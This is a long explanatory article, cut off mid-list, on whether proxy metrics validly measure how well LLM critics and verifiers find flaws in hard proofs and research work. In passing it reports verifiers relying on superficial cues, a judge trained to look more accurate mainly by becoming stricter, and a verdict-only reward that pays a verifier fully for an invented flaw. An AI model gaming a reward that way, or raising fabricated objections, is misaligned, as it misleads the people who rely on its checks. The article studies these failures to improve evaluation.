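# Validity of proxy metrics for evaluating LLM critics and verifiers on hard cases

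## What is measured when a critic or verifier is evaluated?

Large language models (LLMs) now check work as well as produce it. A critic is a model that reads a piece of work, such as a proof, a program or a research paper, and writes what is wrong with it. A verifier is a model that decides whether the work is correct, with or without giving reasons. The verdict is the decision itself, either that the work is correct or incorrect or, between two candidates, which one is better. The rationale is the reasoning behind the verdict, including which flaw the model alleges and where. A judge is a model or person that scores another model's output, which may itself be a critique.

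Usage in the field is looser than this. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies "judge" to any LLM that reads an item with its context and returns a score, a preference or a critique, which covers all three roles. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) is stricter and defines a critique as a claim together with a "witness", evidence such as a counterexample or a failing test that lets a verifier settle the claim.

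People use critics and verifiers in three main ways, and the first is filtering. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) drew 64 answers to each problem from a model and kept only those that a verifier accepted. On one band of mathematics problems, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model trailed the 27-billion-parameter version by 10.3 points before GPT-4o filtered their answers and by 2.5 points afterwards. Filtering can also save expert time. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe a scheme in which the verifier rejects what it can and mathematicians read the rest.

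Verifiers also supply training rewards. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a verifier to score each proof 0, 0.5 or 1, then trained a proof-writing model to raise that score. If such a verifier regularly misses a kind of mistake, training doesn't penalize the proof-writing model for making it.

The remaining use is helping people check work they could not easily check alone. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) describes several schemes for this: critics that point out possible flaws, debates in which two models argue before a judge, and games in which a strong model must write solutions that a weaker one can verify.

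Of these uses, a filter needs only the right verdict, while a person deciding whether to trust a proof needs to know where it breaks and loses time on every unfounded objection. The target quality here is the more demanding one, the ability to find real flaws without raising false ones. To measure it directly, an expert has to check each critique against the work. That is slow, so researchers usually use a proxy metric, which is something quicker to measure.

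### One flawed proof, three critics

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes 888 model-written proofs with expert annotations. One attempts to prove the classical theorem that, among all smooth closed curves enclosing a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. The proof sets up the minimisation problem, shows that any shortest curve must have constant curvature, infers that it must be a circle, and states that the circle is the minimum.

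The expert marked that last step as a fatal error. The argument shows what a shortest curve would look like if one existed, but it doesn't prove that one exists. The gap is easy to miss because the theorem is true, but the same reasoning would prove that 1 is the largest positive whole number: if N is the largest, then N² cannot exceed N, so N must be 1. The expert also noted a recoverable error a few steps earlier, a sign convention mistake that a small correction would fix.

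Three hypothetical critics review the proof. Critic A rejects the proof because it never shows that a shortest curve exists. Critic B also rejects it, but on the ground that a closed curve cannot be parametrised by arc length. That objection is false, since the proof assumes a regular curve and every regular curve has such a parametrisation. Critic C accepts the proof.

Verdict accuracy compares only the bottom line with the expert's. A and B are right, C is wrong.

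Reference matching compares the critique with the expert's written note, and the result depends on how strict the matching is. Kong and colleagues have a model score the match on four levels: 1 for finding every relevant error, 0.75 for finding the fatal error but omitting lesser ones, 0.5 for the right verdict with the wrong reasons, and 0 for a wrong verdict. Critic A therefore scores 0.75 because it omits the sign-convention slip, and Critic B scores 0.5 even though the error it reports is fabricated. For each flawed solution, Recchia and colleagues check only whether the error the critic reports is equivalent to the expert's, and under that rule only A scores. *Tampered ML* (2026), which applies matching to flaws planted in research designs, has one label for critiques that pick the right element for a different reason and another for those that name some other plausible flaw. A critique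 that mentioned only the sign-convention slip would get the second label.

In expert grading, a mathematician checks the critique against the proof. Shao and colleagues had experts rate their verifier's analyses on a three-level scale, based on whether the alleged issues exist and whether they justify the score the verifier gave. Under that standard, A earns full marks and the other two earn none.

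| Scoring method | Critic A: names the gap | Critic B: invents a flaw | Critic C: accepts the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict accuracy | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reference matching, four levels | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Reference matching, all or nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Expert grading | 1 | 0 | 0 |

B scores higher than C on the first two rows. On the target quality, B is, if anything, the worse critic, because both missed the gap and B also sent the reader looking for a problem that does not exist. Even the expert's single score doesn't show this difference, unless the expert counts missed flaws and false alarms separately.

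Matching and expert grading give the same result here only because the expert's note is complete. If a critic found a real flaw that the annotator missed, all-or-nothing matching would give it no credit, while an expert reading afresh could.

### Counting verdicts

The verdicts on a set of items fall into four cells. In the invented counts below, a verifier reads 100 proofs, of which 20 are correct and 80 are flawed.

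| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct proofs | 18 (true positives) | 2 (false negatives) | 20 |
| Flawed proofs | 24 (false positives) | 56 (true negatives) | 80 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct work that the verifier accepts, here 18/20 or 90%. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of flawed work that it rejects, here 56/80 or 70%. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two, 80%. Plain accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, here 74%. It is a poor guide when correct work is rare because, as Nie and colleagues point out, a verifier that rejects everything can then score well. On these counts, such a verifier would have 80% plain accuracy, higher than the actual verifier's, but 50% balanced accuracy, the same as random guessing.

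The two rates can diverge a great deal in practice. On the proofs of Kong and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid ones and rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones, while GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting managed 78.9% and 73.3%. (Those figures score the verdict alone. Averaged over eleven models, TNR falls by 12.3 points once the rationale counts too.)

Precision is the share of accepted proofs that are correct, here 18 out of 42, or 43%. Recall is another name for TPR. Unlike TPR and TNR, precision depends on the proportion of correct proofs in the test set, so with the same two rates it would be 75% if half the proofs were correct.

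Precision also determines how many proofs an expert must read to find each correct one. An expert who checks everything the verifier accepts reads 42 proofs to obtain 18 correct ones, or about 2.3 per correct proof, compared with 5 without the verifier. Nie and colleagues try to minimise this workload. They first cap the share of correct solutions that the verifier may wrongly reject, for instance at 5%, and then seek the highest TNR under that cap.

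Here, "positive" means correct work, so a false positive is a flawed proof that the verifier accepted. Some papers reverse this convention, so readers have to check each time. The instructions for judging a verifier in *ScalePRM* (2025) use "false positive" for marking a sound step as incorrect. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) follows the convention used here and calls a fabricated objection to correct work a false negative. Kong and colleagues use "false positive" both ways, for accepted invalid proofs in their error analysis and for unfounded objections in the prompt for their matching judge.

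The choice changes the numbers a lot. If "positive" meant flawed work, the verifier in the table would, with the same behaviour, have a precision of 56/58, or 97%, instead of 43%.

When the unit is a single alleged flaw rather than a whole proof, the reversal is hard to avoid. Precision is the share of alleged flaws that are real, and recall is the share of real flaws that the critic found. Against the expert's two annotations, Critic A has a precision of 1 and a recall of one half. Critic B has zero for both. Critic C has a recall of zero, and its precision is undefined because it alleged nothing. TNR is also undefined at this level, because nobody can count the flaws that a proof does not have and a critic did not allege.

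### What makes a score valid

Validity is a property of the conclusion drawn from a score, not of the score itself. The American professional standards for educational and psychological testing, quoted by Shepard (2016), define it as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies this to machine learning, following the measurement theorist Michael Kane. In this approach, one states the intended inference and the conditions under which it would hold, then argues that those conditions are met. On a competing account, which *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) attributes to Borsboom, validity depends on whether a real underlying trait causes the score. The TNR of 70% above supports the conclusion that the verifier will spare experts about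 70% of the flawed proofs in a similar batch. It gives much weaker support to the conclusion that the verifier can find what is wrong with them, because every verdict like Critic B's also raised the figure. Extending either conclusion to harder proofs, or to proofs by a stronger author, requires further evidence.

### Three senses of "hard"

That last extension is the one people most want to make, and "harder" can mean at least three things.

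A hard case can mean a problem that few models solve. Zhou and colleagues define difficulty by the average share of correct attempts across 15 models. Their verifiers wrongly rejected correct answers more often as problems got harder, but their success at catching incorrect answers showed no consistent trend. The wrongful rejections occur partly because verifiers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. On hard problems, 39.1% of these rejections contained a mistake in the verifier's own solution.

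Problems with a low solve rate have a greater need for a proxy, because few people can grade the solutions and an answer key has to stand in for them. The key is also less trustworthy on these problems. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists audit six benchmarks. On the three that draw on public sources, they examined questions where every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had failed, and traced 148 of 152 cases to a faulty question, key or grader and the other four to the model's own errors. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after expert correction, although the two scores cover different sets because the audit kept only 116 of 202 questions. Selecting items for their low solve rate therefore collects broken items along with difficult ones, and a verifier that rightly rejects a wrong key's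 answer is marked wrong. Very hard problems also yield few correct solutions, which leaves little data for estimating TPR.

A case can also be hard because the flaw is hard to spot. A strong model may produce a solution that is sound except for one plausible mistake, as in the proof about the circle. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the verifier Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the incorrect mathematics solutions from the weak Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tended to contradict themselves, while strong ones carried an early error through consistently. These models are now old, but the difficulty remains. Nie and colleagues ran their system on 11 OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central mathematical problem, and found mistakes in all of them. Experts confirmed the mistakes, though the main conclusions still held after correction. In a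 paper on the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory, the system reported a mistake that human readers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed.

Proxies are appealing because finding such a flaw can take an expert a long time. But the label "correct" on such work may only mean that nobody has found the flaw yet. If a benchmark had labeled one of those preprints correct, it would have counted a critic's report of the real mistake as a false alarm.

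Finally, a question can be hard because nobody can establish the answer without considerable effort. One example is whether a research proposal is worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score such proposals and then tested whether models preferred the same ones. There is no answer key, so agreement with the researchers is the only practical standard, and checking that standard requires more judgements from people who often disagree. The estimated agreement among the researchers was 53% before discussion, 68% among strongly confident judgements made after discussion, and 77% on the final 92 pairs, each pairing proposals whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. The best model in the study, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of those pairs. The filtering makes the labels more dependable by removing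 close calls, so the 60% is weak evidence about how the model would do on them.

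## Does a score that rises with model capability stay valid on hard cases?

Most arguments for a proxy metric have three steps: stronger models score higher on it, so it measures something real, so researchers can trust it on items harder than the ones they checked it on. Each step can fail, though the argument has some force. If a weak model beat a strong one at finding flaws, most people would suspect the metric, and researchers use the expected ordering of models as a formal test.

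When stronger models score higher, the score is usually an average over many items. If most items are easy, the average can rise while performance on the hard ones stays flat or falls.

A score that rises with model capability measures something real, but not necessarily the ability to find flaws. Many abilities improve together as models improve, including solving problems and writing in the form that graders expect. A score that depended on either of these would also rise, even if it had nothing to do with finding flaws.

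Treating the score as valid on hard cases assumes that whatever links it to finding flaws on easy items also links it to finding flaws on hard ones. A verifier that catches mistakes in school algebra by redoing the calculation will probably keep doing so, but its score there is a poor guide to how it will handle a research proof it could not have written.

### A rising average over a falling part

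Suppose three successive models take a test with 80 easy items and 20 hard ones. These are invented numbers.

| | Easy items (80) | Hard items (20) | All items (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 70% | 50% | 66% |
| Model 2 | 85% | 50% | 78% |
| Model 3 | 95% | 45% | 85% |

The newest model has the lowest score on the hard items, although plotting the last column against model capability would suggest that the metric works well.

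Between the second and third models, the easy score rises 10 points and the hard score falls 5. If hard items make up a share w of the test, the total changes by 10(1 − w) − 5w, so it falls only when more than two thirds of the items are hard.

Reporting the two groups separately doesn't fix this test, because it has too few hard items. With 20 items, a fall from 50% to 45% is a difference of one item, and the standard error of a score near 50% is about 11 points. The test therefore can't show whether the newest model got better or worse on hard items, even though the total score looks like good evidence of progress.

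Something similar happens in real data. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) sorts questions from several ordinary question-answering datasets by difficulty. As models grew, scores on hard questions first fell and then rose, while scores on easy questions initially moved the other way. The two trends roughly cancelled, so the overall score stayed flat for a while and then jumped.

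Pooling scores across problems can also overstate how well a verifier chooses between answers to the same problem. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) examined a verifier that scores proposed fixes to software bugs. Across all bugs, a correct fix outscored an incorrect one 79% of the time, compared with 75% when both fixes were for the same bug. The verifier tended to give higher scores to all fixes for easy bugs, so part of its pooled success came from telling easy bugs from hard ones, which doesn't help someone choose between two fixes for the same bug.

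Pooled error rates can cause much larger forecasting mistakes than a four-point gap suggests. Iyengar also compared a majority vote of nine LLM judge calls with a single call. The system had 64 candidate answers to choose from, and the questions came from GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The forecast based on pooled TPR and TNR was a gain of 10.0 points, but the actual gain was 4.8. A forecast that kept each question's own rates gave 4.6.

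### What difficulty does to a verifier

The fullest evidence on difficulty comes from Zhou and colleagues, who separately varied the problem, the model that wrote the answer and the verifier. They had 15 models answer 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 reasoning questions, 64 times each. The same models then acted as verifiers, each judging eight answers per problem from every model, four correct and four incorrect when there were enough of each. An answer counted as correct if its final result matched the answer key.

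In all three subject areas, harder problems lowered TPR but had no consistent effect on TNR. The exceptions were two models that reason at length before giving a verdict, which also rejected wrong answers more reliably on easier problems. These exceptions may now matter more than the general pattern, because most frontier models now reason this way.

TNR depended much more on which model wrote the answer, and fell sharply as that model became stronger. Strong models fail on fewer and harder problems, which could have produced the same pattern, but TNR still fell when Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every answer-writing model had got wrong at least once.

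One example shows how a verifier can miss a mistake it is able to catch. Two people each pick a number at random from the first six primes, and the probability that the sum is even is 26/36, because both can pick odd primes (25 ways) or both can pick 2 (one way). Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, then contradicted itself and gave a probability of 1. The verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, spotted the contradiction and worked out the right answer. GPT-4o forgot the case where both pick 2 and reached 25/36 through clearly laid-out steps. The same verifier accepted that solution, although it had solved the problem correctly when reviewing Llama's.

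The remaining variable is the verifier's own ability to solve problems. Over all problems, balanced accuracy rose with this ability in something close to a straight line, which is exactly what the usual inference would lead one to expect. Once Zhou and colleagues split the problems by difficulty, the line survived only in the middle:

- On medium problems, which models solved 40 to 50% of the time, the correlation was above 0.9.
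- On hard mathematics problems, with solve rates of 10 to 30%, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65% after some early gains. In the other two subjects it was flat throughout.
- On easy problems, the relationship was linear until verifiers could solve about 90% of them. Above that, small differences in solving ability went with large differences in verification.

This is a milder version of the invented example because the hard-case line is flat instead of falling. The overall score would still mislead someone who used it to pick a verifier for hard problems. In one band of hard mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of about 70%.

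Zhou and colleagues suggest that reliable verification requires a minimum level of solving ability, which none of their models had reached on the hardest problems. If they are right, scores that have plateaued should rise again with stronger models. Their study can't settle this because all 15 models they tested date from 2025 or earlier.

### Proofs at the frontier

Those labels depend on final answers, which many hard cases don't have. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write step-by-step solutions to 80 problems from recent mathematical olympiads. More than three quarters of the resulting items are open-ended, so a verifier can't just check the last line. Mathematical experts then marked every step of 200 solutions. A solution took 90 minutes to grade on average, and the whole job took over 500 hours. The experts marked 780 of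 the 1,860 steps as wrong, including any step that relied on an earlier mistake.

The team tested 29 verifiers on these steps. Five of them give a fair picture of the range.

| Verifier | Correct steps accepted (TPR) | Wrong steps rejected (TNR) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5% | 61.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 96.8% | 15.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4% | 10.1% |

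The weak verifiers accept almost everything. Pandit and colleagues report that the verifiers that write out their reasoning rank roughly in order of their ability to solve very difficult mathematics problems. This supports the usual inference, since models that were better at mathematics tended to be better verifiers on hard items with expert labels.

The scores themselves were much lower on Hard2Verify than on ProcessBench, an older benchmark in which verifiers also look for the first wrong step, but mostly in solutions by weaker models to problems with a single final answer. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model trained to score individual steps, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench and 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Llama-3.3-70B scored 58.0 and 2.5. The score is the harmonic mean of TPR and TNR, so a verifier that accepts everything gets zero. On Hard2Verify, Llama identified the first wrong step in barely 1% of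 the flawed solutions, which no one would have predicted from its ProcessBench score.

Pandit and colleagues also asked whether verifying is easier than solving. They had each of the three models that wrote the solutions check its own work. For each solution, they compared the share of steps the model got right with the share it judged the same way as the experts. The share judged correctly was usually higher, which they take as a hopeful sign that verifiers may not need to be as strong as the models they check.

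The hope may be justified, but this comparison is an easy test. A verifier that marks every step correct agrees with the experts on exactly the steps that the author got right, so it ties with the author. It scores higher if it rejects more wrong steps than correct ones. The marking rule makes that even easier. If a ten-step solution goes wrong at step 4 and every later step depends on it, the author gets 30%, while a verifier that notices the problem one step late gets 90%. So the finding shows that models can often detect that their own solution has gone wrong, but not that they can reliably find where.

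Newer models narrow the gap between weak and strong verifiers, at least on olympiad proofs. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on proofs graded by human experts. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a gap of 11 points between models of very unequal strength. Changing the prompt had a larger effect, lowering GPT-5.2's score by up to 27.3 points, because the stricter, step-by-step prompt led it to reject many correct proofs. A researcher who runs two models with different prompts could therefore easily rank their capability in the wrong order. Kong and colleagues also concluded, from research-style proofs, that stronger general reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model a better verifier.

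### Solving a problem and noticing that it is broken

*Soohak* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separates general ability from flaw-finding more cleanly. Its benchmark has 340 difficult problems to solve, called Challenge, and 99 problems with no proper answer, called Refusal. The Refusal problems are submissions that failed the team's quality control because of contradictions, missing assumptions or answers that were not unique. A model gets credit on these only if it identifies the flaw.

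The table shows the share of problems on which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model and setting | Challenge: solved | Refusal: flaw identified |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2.9% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.6% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.8% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 12.1% | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 15.3% | 28.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium reasoning | 18.5% | 60.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning | 26.5% | 52.5% |
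| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning, longer limit | 29.7% | 55.6% |

Solving improves at every step up in size or computation, but noticing flaws does not. In a later group of Qwen3 models, the 235-billion-parameter model solved about as many Challenge problems as the 30-billion-parameter one, but identified 5.1% of the flaws, compared with 21.2% for the smaller model. Across the eleven models in the main comparison, the rank correlation between the two abilities is only about 0.35. GLM-5 ranked first on the flawed problems and ninth on the solvable ones.

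GPT-OSS-120B's drop from 60.6% to 52.5% amounts to eight problems, too few to conclude that extra reasoning made it worse. The safer conclusion is that a large gain in solving problems brought no visible gain in noticing flaws. The task also differs from a critic's, because the models were trying to solve the problems and hadn't been told to look for flaws. A low score might mean that a model missed the flaw, or that it saw the flaw and answered anyway. A critic told explicitly to find faults might do better. Still, anyone who used problem-solving scores to measure flaw-finding would have ranked these models badly.

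### What has to hold

The ordering of models sometimes holds on hard cases, as it did on olympiad proofs, but not always. A high score on easy items shows that a model is good at finding flaws in hard work only if several conditions hold. The hard flaws must call for the same skill as the easy ones. If the score partly reflects a shortcut, the shortcut must still track flaw-finding on hard items. The labels must be as reliable as they were on easy items, and the mistakes must come from comparable authors, or they may be better hidden. Finally, the scores must not bunch near the top or bottom of the scale, or real differences between models won't show.

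### The same skill

The *Soohak* results are the clearest failure of this condition, but it can also hold for some kinds of flaw and fail for others. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested seven judges on pairs of answers in which one answer had a planted flaw: a false fact, reversed logic, an overstatement or a missing qualification. On 245 pairs that had fooled at least one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall accuracy, 89.7%, but caught only 59.2% of the missing qualifications. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 80.5% overall accuracy but caught about 70% of them.

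Li and colleagues built a second hard set of 139 pairs without looking at the judges' errors, because choosing pairs the judges got wrong could distort the comparison. On this set, the two judges best at spotting omissions ranked in the bottom three of the seven overall. Seven judges are too few to show that this pattern is general. But in hard work the fatal flaw is often an omission, such as the missing proof that a shortest curve exists in the argument about the circle. A test made up mostly of false facts would favour judges that are worse at catching such flaws.

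Locating a flaw is also a different task from detecting that one exists. GPT-5 rejected 93.7% of the flawed solutions in Hard2Verify when it marked them step by step, but it correctly identified the first wrong step in 62.7% of them when asked for it directly.

### The shortcut

The most common shortcut for a verifier is to solve the problem itself and compare answers. Suppose a verifier solves a share s of the problems and accepts an answer only if it matches its own, without checking the reasoning. It accepts a correct answer exactly when it has solved the problem, so its TPR is s. If there are k possible answers and wrong ones are spread evenly, it accepts a wrong answer only when it has reached the same wrong answer, so its TNR is 1 − (1 − s)/(k − 1).

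When k is large, as with open numerical answers, TNR is close to 1 and balanced accuracy is close to (1 + s)/2. A verifier that solves 40% of the problems scores about 70%, and one that solves 80% scores about 90%. The score rises linearly with capability even though the verifier has found no flaws. The linear trend that Zhou and colleagues found on medium problems is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because comparing answers would also produce one.

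This shortcut fails on hard problems. If a question has three options and the verifier always gets the answer wrong, TPR is 0 and TNR is 50%, so balanced accuracy is 25%, well below random guessing. Zhou and colleagues found below-chance scores on their hardest reasoning questions and give this explanation. The shortcut can't be used for proofs, because they have no final answer to compare.

Mathematical ability can even make a verifier more likely to accept an incomplete proof. Naik and colleagues describe verifiers that fill gaps in a proof themselves and then accept the result. A stronger model can fill more gaps, so this failure might get worse with capability unless the prompt is written to prevent it. One of the best-performing prompts in their study has the model repair the proof first, then reject it if the repair was more than trivial.

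### The labels

Suppose a label is wrong with probability e, independently of what the verifier does. A verifier that is truly right with probability a then scores a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e, and the gap between any two verifiers is multiplied by 1 − 2e. If 5% of labels are wrong, verifiers that are right 80% and 90% of the time score 77% and 86%. If 25% are wrong, they score 65% and 70%, so the measured gap is half the real one.

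Assuming that label errors are independent is optimistic. If labels tend to be wrong where a careful reader would disagree with the key, the better verifier's score falls more than the worse one's, and their ranking can flip. In their physics audit, Ansari and colleagues traced nearly all of a strong model's consistent failures on public-source questions to faulty items, which suggests that this is a practical concern.

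A benchmark's overall error rate doesn't show whether scores are valid on its hardest problems, because the errors may be concentrated there. For *Soohak*, outside reviewers flagged about 5% of a random sample, which Son and colleagues treat as an upper limit on serious errors. Five percent of the 1,042 solvable problems in the full collection is 52. If all 52 were among the 340 Challenge problems, 15% of the Challenge problems would have errors. The actual distribution is unknown, but Son and colleagues note that harder problems take more effort to check.

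Some hard cases have no firm correct label. In *STRIVE* (Baghel, Chrabaszcz et al., 2026), people and models judged how plausible everyday events are, such as a hockey player catching a football with their hands on a football pitch. People disagreed most about events near the boundary between plausible and implausible. Models also did worst there, and the best one reached only 57% on events meant to be slightly implausible. The same problem affects judgements about research proposals, like those in *TASTE*, although the task in *STRIVE* isn't flaw-finding. When people disagree, a low score can reflect a poor judge or an unsettled question, and you can't tell which from the score alone.

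### The authors of the mistakes

This condition fails more consistently than any of the others. Hard2Verify breaks down results for three verifiers by the model that wrote the answer, and all three caught mistakes most easily in answers by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of those models. The pattern also appears in checks that involve no language model. Iyengar measured how often incorrect programs written by 17 models passed a standard set of tests. The share that passed ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, and its rank correlation with the models' ability was 0.97.

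A stronger model's explanations may not make its answers easier to judge. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) compares seven models by how well their justifications help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. On all five benchmarks, the most accurate models tended to rank near the bottom, while OLMo2-7B, one of the weakest, often came first. The readers were language models, so human readers might fare differently.

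Leniency may explain some of this effect. Iyengar tested 19 reward models, which give each answer a numerical score, on answers by a weaker and a stronger Llama model. With a fixed pass mark, 16 of the 19 passed more of the stronger model's wrong answers than of the weaker model's. The difference disappeared when he set a separate pass mark for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed. The stronger model's answers had scored higher whether they were right or wrong.

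Verifiers that give a plain verdict may also become more lenient as authors get stronger. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, TPR rose slightly with author strength, which is consistent with growing leniency. But TPR was already high, so we can't tell how much of the fall in TNR leniency explains. A plain verdict has no pass mark to adjust. The closest substitute is to change how strict the prompt is, but the results of Naik and colleagues show that this is a crude control.

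If the easy items in a test come from weak models and the hard ones from strong models, nobody can tell whether the difficulty of the problems or the strength of the models changed the score. Comparing ProcessBench with Hard2Verify has this problem, since Hard2Verify has harder questions, solutions from stronger models and more open-ended tasks. When the model a verifier checks is replaced, the verifier needs a new test, even if it scored well on the old model's mistakes and the problems stay the same.

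### Room to move

On the full test set of Li and colleagues, most judges scored above 90% on most kinds of item, and the differences between them nearly vanished but reappeared on the hard subsets. An easy test with scores this close barely ranks the judges, so it can't be used to rank them for hard cases.

Hard tests often fail to separate weak verifiers because their scores cluster near chance. Llama-3.3-70B's balanced accuracy on the individual steps of Hard2Verify is only 54.3%, because it accepts 98% of correct steps but also 90% of wrong ones. Several other weak verifiers score within a few points of it for the same reason, so their order is very little help in predicting which would find more flaws. Problems that no model can solve also add nothing to a ranking. In *Soohak*, 124 of the 340 Challenge problems were not solved by any of the evaluated models.

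A flat trend near the floor is therefore ambiguous. The metric may have stopped measuring the ability to find flaws, or it may still be measuring that ability in models that lack it. Zhou and colleagues' results on hard mathematics problems are more informative because balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65%, leaving plenty of room for scores to rise or fall. On those problems, further gains in problem-solving ability did not improve verification.

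## What goes wrong when only the verdict is scored?

A critic may reject a flawed proof because it found the flaw, or because it rejects most proofs. Scoring only the verdict gives equal credit for both. This rarely matters on easy items, where the critic usually finds the flaw, but on hard ones it can reverse the ranking of two critics.

Suppose a critic finds the real flaw in flawed work with probability d. When it misses the flaw, it still rejects the work with probability g, on some mistaken or trivial ground. Its true negative rate is then

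TNR = d + (1 − d)g

With d at 0.95, TNR stays between 95% and 100% for any g, so the score tracks flaw-finding closely. With d at 0.05, TNR can be anything from 5% to 100%, depending almost entirely on how strict the critic is.

The two critics in this table are invented.

| | Strict critic | Better critic |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the real flaw (d) | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Rejects anyway after missing it (g) | 0.80 | 0.20 |
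| TNR | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Share of right rejections based on the real flaw | 12% | 68% |
| TPR, if it also rejects correct work at rate g | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.51 | 0.62 |

The strict critic has almost twice the TNR of the better one, though it finds a third as many flaws.

Balanced accuracy ranks the two critics correctly. If a critic rejects correct work at the same rate g, its TPR is 1 − g and its balanced accuracy is ½ + d(1 − g)/2. Strictness now lowers the score, and a critic that never finds a flaw gets 50% however strict it is. The score still depends on g as well as d, so a critic with d = 0.5 and g = 0.5 scores about the same as the better critic in the table. Penalizing g is reasonable for most uses, since unfounded objections waste people's time. Anyone who wants d alone can calculate it as d = 1 − (1 − TNR)/TPR.

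This formula changes how two of the models compare on the proofs of Kong and colleagues. GPT-5.2 rejected 65.0% of the invalid proofs and Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 49.0%, but GPT-5.2 also rejected 33.1% of the valid ones, against 6.0% for Gemini. The formula gives a d of about 0.48 for GPT-5.2 and 0.46 for Gemini, so GPT-5.2's greater strictness could account for nearly all of the 16-point gap in TNR.

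### When flawed work looks different

That calculation assumes that a critic that misses the flaw is as likely to reject flawed work as correct work. The assumption fails if flawed work tends to be shorter, messier or on different topics. A critic that never finds a flaw in a proof but tends to reject short ones might reject 70% of flawed proofs and 30% of correct ones. Its balanced accuracy would be 70%, well above the better critic's.

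Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, showed that classifiers using only superficial cues can predict human verdicts on proofs more accurately than some LLMs. They took 292 model-written proofs with human verdicts and tested two classifiers that cannot follow an argument. The first was a fixed rule that rejected a proof if the problem contained the word "triangle", otherwise accepted it if the proof contained three hyphens in a row, and rejected everything else. It was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. The second was a small neural network trained on numerical summaries of the text. It was right 75% of the time, more than five points above Claude Sonnet 4.

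The rule works because language models often get geometry wrong, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which produced more correct proofs than the others, use hyphens to separate sections. These scores are plain accuracies, but the same cues would also raise balanced accuracy. Full-sized language models can have similar biases. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) describes an attempt to use cheaper models as proof verifiers that ended because the models were either too inaccurate or significantly biased towards certain models' proofs.

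To remove these cues, Mahdavi and colleagues built a second test from 19 hard problems with whole-number answers. For each problem they collected equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, so knowing the problem or the author doesn't help a verifier. They measured precision, the share of accepted solutions that were right. Precision is a good choice because, if g is the same for correct and flawed work, it equals 1/(2 − d) on a half-and-half set and doesn't depend on strictness.

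Training a judge only to match human verdicts raised its precision on 204 competition proofs from 22.9% to 54.0%. On the balanced set, its precision rose only from 60.4% to 62.6%, which is within the noise, while the share of correct solutions it accepted fell from 67.4% to 17.2%. These figures imply that its TNR on the balanced set rose from about 56% to about 90%. TNR alone would therefore have shown a gain of 34 points, even though the judge had mostly become stricter.

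A solution can reach the right answer with gaps in its reasoning, so some of the new rejections may have been correct. However, Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the judge learned to detect missing justifications and adjust its threshold without getting much better at following the mathematics. A stricter prompt, without any training, did about as well on the competition proofs.

### Full reward for an invented flaw

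Training a verifier only on its verdicts makes the problem worse, because the reward doesn't depend on whether its objections are real. Shao and colleagues ran into this with DeepSeekMath-V2, whose verifier wrote an analysis of each proof before scoring it. Apart from a check on format, the reward was 1 minus the distance between the verifier's score and the expert's. Critic B would have earned the full reward for giving the proof about the circle a 0, even though it invented the flaw it reported.

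Their remedy was meta-verification, in which a second model checks the verifier's analysis. It has four steps:

1. Train a first verifier on the experts' proof scores.
2. Have experts grade that verifier's analyses, as described earlier.
3. Train a meta-verifier to predict those grades. It reads the problem, the proof and the analysis, lists what is wrong with the analysis and gives it a quality score.
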